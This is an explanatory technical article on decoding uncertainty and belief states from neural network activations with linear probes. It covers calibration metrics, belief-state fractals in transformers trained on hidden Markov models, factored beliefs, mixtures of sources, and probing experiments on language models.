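# Linear decoding of uncertainty and belief states from neural network activations

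## What does it mean to decode uncertainty or a belief from a network?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Anyone with access to those numbers can check whether a simple formula recovers some quantity from them, such as the part of speech of a word or the state of a board game. The simplest formula in common use is a weighted sum, which is called a linear probe when it is fitted for this purpose. Researchers who study uncertainty fit linear probes to two targets. One is the network's belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of something the input does not show directly. The other is the chance that the network's own answer is right.

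Researchers want to decode a model's chance of being right largely because the confidence that language models state in words is often inaccurate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters gave its answers an average probability near 50%, but only about 37% of them were correct. If the model's activations contain a better estimate, users could rely on that instead, and researchers would need to explain why it differs from the stated one.

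### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through the computation in detail. The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. The update fits on one line in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026); with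 h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ, it is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

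An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers with 64 numbers in each activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a language model with 4,096 numbers in each activation and 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream. Researchers often read the activation at the last token position because attention only runs backwards, so only that position has access to the whole input. Some average over many positions instead.

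### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes under that name for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A linear probe has the form

prediction = Wa + c,

where a is the activation, W a matrix of weights and c a list of constants. Shai and colleagues used exactly this to predict a belief over three hidden states from 64-number activations. W then holds 3 × 64 = 192 weights and c holds three constants, and least squares picks the values that make the average squared error smallest.

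For a yes-or-no target, such as whether an answer is right, the probe computes a score s = w·a + c and passes it through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting adjusts the weights so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Because this problem is convex, fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

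The researcher runs the network on many inputs with its weights frozen, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, and labels each activation. They then fit the probe on some of the examples and score it on the rest. A linear formula with 4,096 weights and a constant can match almost any 4,097 labels perfectly, even labels set by coin flips, so a good fit on the fitting data doesn't show that the probe has found a real pattern. To test theirs, Shai and colleagues fitted it on only 20% of the data and found about the same error as when they fitted it on all of it. The choice of layer can also distort the result. As *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes, many studies fit a probe at every layer and often at every position, and a researcher who picks the best of them on the test data will get an inflated score.

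The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible probe might compute the answer itself from more basic information in the activations, in which case we would learn little about the network from its success. Alain and Bengio use information theory to point out that no layer can contain more information about the label than the input did, so finding that the information is present is a weak result. But the form of the information changes from layer to layer. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture would help a person escape the lion in time. A linear probe measures whether the information is in a form that a weighted sum can extract. That form also matters for the network because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

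*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly. Researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be, and some fit a small nonlinear probe alongside a linear one.

### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

The most readily available measure of a model's uncertainty is the spread of its next-token distribution. This is usually measured by the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit for an even split between two tokens and 2 bits for an even split among four. A wide spread often reflects only a choice of words. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "The" as the first token of its reply. *Uncertainty quantification for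 trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a common remedy called semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other, and taking the entropy over the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris have a semantic entropy of zero.

A belief over a hidden variable is different from the spread of the next-token distribution, as a small example from Shai and colleagues shows. A process repeatedly emits the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The hidden variable is the current position in the pattern. An observer who arrives at a random moment and sees 0, 1 can be certain that the coin flip comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell which of two equally likely positions the process is in. Either the 0 was the coin flip and the pattern now starts again with 0, or the 1 was the coin flip and a fixed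 1 comes next. Both observers should have the same next-token distribution, with a 50% chance of 0, but their different beliefs about the position lead to different predictions for the symbol after that. It is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 1, 0. This process is a simple case of a hidden Markov model, a type of model that moves among unseen states and emits visible symbols with known probabilities. An experimenter can use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief after any sequence from such a model and compare a probe's output with it.

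The chance that an answer is right depends on the match between the model's output and the facts. The observer who has seen 0, 1 is certain of the hidden state but will still guess the next symbol wrongly half the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses two versions of the probability of being right. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it answers. The target for P(IK) is the fraction of the model's answers to a question that are correct, so if it answers 30 times and is right 21 times, the target is 0.7.

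The spread of a model's sampled answers often indicates, to some degree, how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found a case where this measure gets worse with scale. On a set of Python programming problems, their larger models solved harder problems but often produced many different correct programs, so a wide spread did not indicate failure. Wrong answers can also have a narrow spread. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports wrong answers even among the 5% of cases where a model's own samples varied least, and disagreement with other models helped identify them.

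Any of these quantities can reflect randomness in the world or ignorance in the model. Uncertainty is called aleatoric if no further information would remove it, as with the flip of a fair coin, and epistemic if more knowledge would reduce it. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks a fact, while "Vänern is" has many natural continuations however much the model knows. To label ordinary text, they compared a small model with a much larger one and counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the large model was sure. They then trained linear probes on the small model's activations to predict the label. The labels are imperfect because the large model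 is ignorant of some things too.

The distinction matters in practice because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for looking it up or leaving the decision to someone else. But researchers don't agree on how to define the boundary. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a learner that has narrowed the options down to a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so methods meant to separate them measured nearly the same thing. A probe for "epistemic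 uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret unless its labels are clearly defined.

### R-squared, AUROC and calibration error

For a numerical target such as a belief, the standard score is R-squared, which is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose the true probabilities of some hidden state on four inputs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the probe predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The probe's squared errors total 0.03. Always guessing the average, 0.5, gives 0.30, so R-squared is 1 − 0.03/0.30 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and a bad probe can score below zero on held-out data.

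A correctness probe can be measured in two separate ways. One is discrimination, which is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. This is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three right answers at confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six possible pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.83. The score also depends on which cases are in the test. Ahdritz and colleagues report values above 0.9 for their probes on a version of the task that leaves out tokens where the large model's uncertainty was intermediate.

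Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is computed by grouping answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If seven of ten answers at 0.9 confidence are right, and six of ten at 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. Sarfati and colleagues plot reliability in bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, so small differences in ECE between papers may be due only to binning.

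A confidence signal can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical confidences can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, and it gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.45. Any change that preserves the order of the confidences, such as halving them all, leaves the AUROC unchanged. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and an outcome of 0 or 1, is sensitive to both calibration and ranking.

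The forecasting model from the opening is a real case. Its stated confidence and a probe on its activations were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 0.93, about 70% of its answers were right. This probe applied its weighted sum to averaged products of activations, so it is closely related to a linear probe but not strictly one.

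### A ladder of four claims

Phrases such as "the network represents its uncertainty" cover claims of very different strength. Four of them form a ladder:

1. The information can be decoded: a probe recovers the quantity from held-out activations.
2. Training put it there: the probe does clearly better than it would on an untrained network or on the input alone.
3. The network uses it: changing the decoded quantity inside the network changes the output as predicted.
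4. The network reports it: the model's own answers or stated confidence agree with it.

Decoding a quantity from a network does not show that the network learned to represent it. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes had an error rate of 8% on the input and 2% after layers whose weights were still random. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, get a similar result in a simulation with two hidden coordinates. A linear probe on an untrained network with about 100 output features gives an R-squared close to 1, because some weighted sum of a rich enough set of random features fits almost any smooth target.

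It is harder to determine whether a network uses the information it contains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, contrasts two experiments. In one, researchers adjusted a language model's activations in the direction given by a probe for singular and plural, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. In the other, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the activations, and how easily a property could be decoded did not reliably predict how much the model's performance suffered. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, accordingly treats decoding a signal and using it to steer the model as separate tests.

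Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, tested all four claims on the same material, though their target was geometry rather than uncertainty. They gave eight open-weight language models technical sketches written as text. A linear probe for the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, scored 0.68 to 0.72, where chance is about 0.13. This was 0.17 to 0.22 higher than the same probe scored on untrained copies of the models, so training had contributed a good deal. A probe for whether the whole sketch had too few, too many or the right number of constraints scored 0.72 to 0.74, but untrained copies reached 0.68 to 0.69, so this result is weaker evidence of learning. When the models were asked to name the relation between two shapes, they scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Adding a direction to the activations did not reliably push a model toward a particular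 answer either. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs substantially raised the scores of the three models tested, which shows that the poor answers could be corrected. It does not show that the tuned models used the information the probe decoded, since a decision-tree method given only the raw coordinates also reached about 0.70.

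## Do transformers trained on prediction hold belief states that a linear map can read?

To test whether a network holds a belief state, researchers train a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden Markov model (HMM). The training data does not include the hidden states. The researchers then fit a linear probe from the transformer's activations to the correct beliefs.

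### Updating a belief by hand

Shai and colleagues used an HMM called Mess3 for their main experiment. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three visible symbols with the same names. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

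An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the symbols starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For each new symbol, the observer first adjusts the belief to allow for a possible move between states. They then multiply the probability of each state by the chance that it would emit that symbol, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the first symbol is A. The belief is even across the three states, and it stays even after a possible move between them. The new belief is therefore proportional to the states' probabilities of emitting A, which are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. These already sum to 1, so the new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

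Now suppose a B follows. After the possible move, the probability of state A is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725,

and the same calculation gives 0.11375 for each of B and C. Multiplying by the chances of emitting a B gives 0.0579 for state A, 0.0967 for state B and 0.0085 for state C. Their sum, 0.163, is the probability that the observer should have given to seeing a B. Dividing by it gives the new belief, about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

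Earlier symbols still affect the belief. After the sequence A, A, B, the belief is about (0.540, 0.423, 0.037), so the extra A at the start makes it more likely that the B was a stray symbol from state A.

Both steps fit into one formula. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. For symbol A, the entry for staying in state A is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If the row vector η is the current belief, the next one is

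η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

A belief over three states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. Any two of them determine the third, so every such belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. The general shape is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

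Each symbol moves every point in the triangle according to a fixed rule. The rule for symbol A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one near corner A. Corner A moves only to (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), while corner B moves to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033). The belief after any sequence ending in A therefore lies inside this smaller triangle. That triangle contains three still smaller ones, one for each possible second-to-last symbol. The nesting continues at every scale, so the beliefs form a fractal, a set made of shrunken copies of itself.

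So a process with three hidden states requires a predictor to distinguish infinitely many beliefs. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, treats this as the normal case, because predicting a sequence requires more than generating it: the predictor has to work out from limited evidence which state the process might be in. The fractal is also a demanding test, since nothing in a string such as ABABCAB suggests it, so a researcher would be unlikely to find it in a network's activations by chance.

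### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues used a four-layer transformer that took in up to ten symbols at a time. Each layer had one attention head, a unit that selects and combines information from earlier positions. After training, they ran every possible sequence through the transformer, recorded the activations after the last layer and fitted the linear map described earlier. The map's outputs formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to typical errors of 0.02 or less in each probability.

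They checked in several ways that the method had not created the pattern. They first repeated the regression on copies of the network saved at different points in training. Early copies gave a shapeless cloud, and the fractal sharpened gradually as training went on. The regression error also fell along with the prediction loss, so copies that predicted better gave more accurate beliefs.

The second check was the test on held-out data mentioned earlier, a cross-validation that they repeated 1,000 times with different random splits.

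The third check tested whether a linear map from 64 dimensions to two could produce almost any picture. They kept the same fractal of target points but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point. With these labels, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations give no information about the targets. We would expect this result, because the map has only 65 adjustable numbers for each state, too few to memorise arbitrary labels for the 88,572 sequences of one to ten symbols.

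These checks establish that the map reads real information about the beliefs, but they do not fully settle how much training contributed. On other synthetic processes, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports accurate linear decoding of beliefs but no reliable advantage for a trained transformer over an untrained one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network uses the information the map reads. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that the answer for this network depends on how the map is fitted.

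Mess3 is also a limited test because a network that represented only the correct next-symbol probabilities could pass it. The update implies that the next symbol is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659 × (the current probability of state A), and the same holds for B and C. The whole belief is therefore a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities.

### Beliefs about more than the next symbol

Shai and colleagues used a second process to distinguish between the two possibilities. The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process repeatedly emits two new random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states, and an observer who doesn't know where a group of three begins can arrive at 36 different beliefs. Many of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

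On RRXOR, the regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but succeeded on the activations from all layers joined into one vector. Distances between pairs of belief states decoded from this vector matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R-squared of only 0.31. So the activations distinguish situations that call for the same next-symbol prediction.

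Regression on the joined vector has at least four times as many weights as regression on a single layer, and it fits at most 2,046 strings of up to ten bits. The cross-validation and shuffling were done on Mess3, so the RRXOR fit has been checked less thoroughly for overfitting.

Training on the next symbol can preserve distinctions that do not affect that symbol, because they can affect the prediction of later symbols, even ones far ahead. For example, the two observers of the 0, 1, R pattern described earlier gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the symbol after it. A predictor that treated their situations as the same would therefore do worse one step later.

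A theorem from computational mechanics makes this argument exact for recurrent networks, which carry all their information about the past in a single state. If such a network predicts each next symbol as well as possible, its state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to any part of the future. The argument is weaker for transformers, because attention lets a later position compute what is needed from the earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues therefore present the extension to transformers as a hypothesis. The RRXOR result fits their expectation that the information is present somewhere across the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last layer, where only the next prediction is needed.

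The theory also doesn't specify how the activations will represent the information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly in its activations. Even on Mess3, good predictions don't require a linear representation. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so the last layer only has to provide the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities as weighted sums, whereas a belief is linear in the probabilities themselves. The evidence that ordinary training produces activations from which a linear map can read the belief is therefore experimental, and a different architecture or training method might not give the same result.

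### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating is sequential, because the belief after ten symbols depends on the belief after nine. Attention handles all positions at once. In the first layer, what an attention head adds at one position is a weighted sum of vectors, and each vector depends on only one symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out which beliefs a sum of this kind can produce, and compared them with the activations of transformers trained on many versions of Mess3. Their formula is

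constrained belief = π + Σ (belief given one symbol alone − π),

where π is the belief before any evidence and the sum runs over all the symbols so far. Each symbol contributes a separate correction, which takes no account of the others.

The sequence A, B shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. Given only the latest symbol, B, the belief would be (0.075, 0.85, 0.075), which is a correction of (−0.258, 0.517, −0.258) to the even starting belief. Given only the A one step earlier, the belief about the current state would be (0.7725, 0.114, 0.114), a correction of (0.439, −0.220, −0.220). Adding both corrections to the starting belief gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145). These numbers sum to 1, but they are not a probability distribution because one is negative. They rank the three states in the same order as the exact answer, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Something after the attention block has to turn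 the rough sum into the correct belief.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in the activations of single-layer transformers. The activations formed a fractal matching the constrained formula after the attention block, and another matching the exact beliefs after the feed-forward block. The researchers found these patterns with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which activations vary most. This method doesn't use the true beliefs, so the shapes can't be a product of fitting to them, which addresses the worry about regression more directly than the shuffled labels do.

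The formula also predicts the attention weights. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction from a symbol n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.05, a symbol ten steps back has about a fifth of the influence of the current one. The trained networks' attention weights fell with distance at nearly the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols were present. The vectors that attention added for the three symbols pointed towards the three corners of the triangle.

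When x is greater than 1/3, the process is less likely to stay in its state than to move to any given one of the other two, and 1 − 3x is negative. A symbol's influence should then change sign with each step back. At x = 0.45, for example, the first three factors are −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head did predict worse on such data and had an incomplete version of the belief geometry. Adding a second head fixed this, with one head providing the positive terms and the other the negative ones. The theory can explain the failure from the probabilities of the data, which is useful because a good match between two pictures could have other causes.

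The formula matches the activations best when a state emits its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The deviations grow gradually outside this range, and the original experiment used 0.85. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not work out exactly how the feed-forward block converts one fractal into the other. They added multi-layer transformers in the published version of the paper, and they describe the later layers as refining the first layer's approximation.

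This account does not cover RRXOR. An earlier symbol alone gives no information about the current hidden state, because it could have been any of the three symbols in a group and the bits it combines with are random. Every correction except the one from the latest symbol is therefore zero. A transformer has to use several symbols jointly to improve its estimate of the state, which may partly explain why the belief is spread over several layers.

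### Several hidden variables at once

A full belief needs many more dimensions when the data depends on several hidden variables. Two independent three-state processes have nine joint states, so a belief over them has eight degrees of freedom. Five such processes have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, which gives 242 degrees of freedom. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the full belief for a realistic board game or for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream.

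A network can save most of this space if beliefs about the different variables are independent. The probability of each joint state is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the network can hold one belief per variable without losing information. If process n has dₙ states, the joint belief needs d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). For five three-state processes, the separate beliefs need 10 dimensions in total.

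In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 possible tokens. The transformer saw only the token's number, with no indication that it came from five parts. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3. The other two were generalised HMMs, which follow the same update formula but allow negative numbers in the matrices, so the three-number vector they track need not be a probability distribution.

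Linear regression recovered the belief for each of the five processes. This result can't distinguish separate beliefs from a joint belief, because the belief about one process is a sum of entries in the joint belief, and a linear probe could compute that sum. The researchers therefore counted how many dimensions the activations occupied. About 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance before training, and 11 did after training. By this measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief 135. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, which might have ruled out a joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

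They also asked whether the five beliefs occupied separate directions. For each process, they varied its outputs while holding those of the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations changed. The five counts summed to 14, while all the changes together occupied 12 dimensions. The two numbers would have been equal if the directions had been perpendicular, so the directions overlapped slightly. The separation was already visible in the embeddings, before any attention or feed-forward block. Training had arranged the vectors for the 432 tokens in about 12 dimensions according to the hidden parts of each token.

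In a further experiment, the researchers added noise by giving each token some probability of being replaced with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and a genuine token provides evidence about all five processes at once. The correct beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and keeping separate beliefs loses information needed for the best prediction. The transformers still began by compressing their activations to around 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed near that number, and with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions during training. This suggests that transformers have a bias towards separate beliefs, at least early in training. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently.

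This result is encouraging for people building probes, because a probe for one hidden variable could work without the network representing every combination of variables, which no network could do for ordinary text. The experiment provides less evidence about how networks represent the distant future because, as with Mess3, the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with the prediction for that part's next output.

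### Mixtures of sources

In the processes described so far, every sequence comes from the same generator, but language models train on text from many sources, such as forum posts, manuals and computer code. Each document usually comes from just one. Such data is called non-ergodic because each sequence's source is fixed at the start and never changes. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai of the research organisation Simplex worked out what beliefs a model needs to predict such data.

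In their simplest example, someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps flipping it. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 40% of the time. After two heads, the probability that it is coin 1 is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.8. A coin has no hidden state of its own, so the only thing to infer is which coin was picked.

If each source is itself an HMM, the observer has to infer both which source is active and what state it is in. For two Mess3 sources the belief consists of six numbers,

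(w₁b₁, w₂b₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two sources and b₁ and b₂ are the three-state beliefs that would apply if each were the active one. As evidence builds up in favour of source 1, w₁ approaches 1 and its triangle of possible beliefs grows to full size, while the triangle for source 2 shrinks towards a point. Plotted for all values of the weight, each source's triangles form a cone with a fractal cross-section.

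Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 127 symbols from two Mess3 sources with different parameters. Both sources used the same three symbols, so no single symbol could reveal which one was active. A linear map from the activations after the third layer recovered the six-number belief with an R-squared of about 0.985 on held-out sequences, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The two cones were clearly visible.

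This is a stronger test than the original Mess3 experiment. The six-number belief has five degrees of freedom, but the probabilities of three possible next symbols have only two, so sequences with almost the same next-symbol prediction can have very different beliefs. A linear map distinguished such sequences using a single layer, without the joined vector that RRXOR required. Ray and colleagues add that the geometry emerges most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small, so the clean geometry may depend partly on a training choice that other networks do not share.

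Inferring a source also has visible effects on predictions. In a 2025 progress report, Simplex describes networks trained on flips from 29 coins with evenly spaced biases. An ideal observer who sees flips of the fair coin at first gets worse at predicting them, because a single head makes the coins biased towards heads more likely, and only a longer run of flips corrects this. The trained networks showed the same temporary rise in loss. Simplex argues that a language model similarly improves at a task after a few examples in the prompt because the examples help it identify the kind of source.

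The theory in all this work describes the best possible predictor for the training data. It specifies which situations such a predictor must distinguish but, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, makes no prediction about sequences held out of training. Whether beliefs remain accurate on those sequences depends on how the network arranges them. The paper hypothesizes that transformers give similar representations to situations that call for similar predictions, which would let them update sensibly on unseen combinations of evidence.

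## Do language models hold such belief states about ordinary text?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers wrote the process that generated the data, so they could use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief after every symbol. Nobody can do this for English, because a passage of ordinary text depends on its topic, its tone, the writer's purpose and much else, and there is no full list of these variables or of the probabilities with which they change. Researchers therefore have no correct belief about these variables to use as a probe's target.

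Researchers use several substitutes. Some add a hidden variable they chose to text, give a language model artificial sequences from a known source, or fine-tune it on a task with an exact Bayesian solution. Others search the activations for the shape that belief states would form, or use the model's own answers as the target.

### A hidden variable planted in text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a teacher model while it wrote training text for another language model. The teacher was Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion parameters. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Jerpelea picked eight directions that were nearly perpendicular and were not active together in natural text, and added one of them to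 the teacher's activations at every token.

The hidden variable was the direction in use, which moved around a ring of eight states. At each token, it stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and moved to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it stayed in a state for about 20 tokens on average. The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each in this way.

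A transformer normally stores some of its computations from earlier tokens and reuses them, which would have let old steering leak into later text. Jerpelea had the teacher recompute them from the plain text at every step. Each token then depended only on the visible text and the current direction, which makes the correct belief computable. After a token x, an ideal observer runs the teacher once with each of the eight directions and notes the probability of x each time. The new belief in direction j is proportional to

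(Σᵢ bᵢTᵢⱼ) × Pⱼ(x),

where bᵢ is the old belief in direction i, Tᵢⱼ the probability of moving from i to j, and Pⱼ(x) the teacher's probability for x under direction j. This is the same update as for Mess3, with a language model in place of the fixed table of emission probabilities.

Jerpelea then trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone, and fitted a linear probe to predict the observer's beliefs from its activations. On held-out documents, the best layer reached an R-squared of 0.49. The state with the highest decoded probability was the true one for 57.7% of tokens. Random guessing would be right for 12.5%, and the observer, who knows both the teacher and the ring, was right for 76.2%.

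Jerpelea trained a second student on text steered with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying, but with jumps to any of the other seven states. This student had no ring to learn, yet a probe on its activations still reached an R-squared of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52 on the ring documents. Each token gives a little evidence about the current direction, whatever the previous one was, so a student that has learned what text looks like under each direction can add up the evidence from recent tokens and get most of the way to the correct belief. Knowing the ring helps mainly after a change, when it narrows the candidates for the new direction from seven to two.

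Most of the score of 0.49 could therefore come from recognising the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the student learned how the variable moves. Jerpelea checked this by scoring only the tokens before the first change in each document, where there is no earlier state to help. The two students' scores were then indistinguishable, as expected if the ring explains the gap. This is fairly good evidence that the student learned which changes are likely, but it doesn't show that the student updates a belief token by token, since comparing the latest stretch of text with the one before it could help similarly. Jerpelea tested only one ring, one set of directions and one teacher, and did not intervene on the student's activations.

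Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states themselves, as distinct from beliefs about them, lie on a ring in the student's activations. The average activations for the eight states formed a circle in the right order. But activations just after a change still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging could produce a circle even if the states were not arranged in one. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation, though a fainter one remained in other directions. The fainter circle accounted for 38% of the variance among the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Shapes in activations can also mislead by reflecting a quantity related to the one the probe was meant to find. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes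 to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied language models doing arithmetic and attributed 81% of the shapes they tested to such quantities.

### Sequences of numbers

Jerpelea's student trained on text that contained the planted variable throughout. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead studied a general-purpose model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.2-1B, which had to work out the hidden quantities from its prompt. The prompts were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read its whole predicted distribution for the next number from its output. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the distribution that had produced the list.

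They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and found that the activations moved along a smooth curve rather than a straight line. A linear probe that sorted activations into nine possible means was still correct 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe fitted to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse at separating 350 from 400, and worse again at higher means. The direction that corresponds to a higher mean changes along the curve, so a researcher needs several probes that each cover a short stretch of it.

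The curve also affects steering. To move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, a common method subtracts the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and adds half the difference. This leads to the midpoint of a straight line between two points on the curve, which is off the curve. When Sarfati and colleagues did this, the model's predictions reached a mean of 500 but became much more spread out than they should have been. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Straight-line steering meant to change one part of a belief, such as its mean, can therefore also change another, such as its spread.

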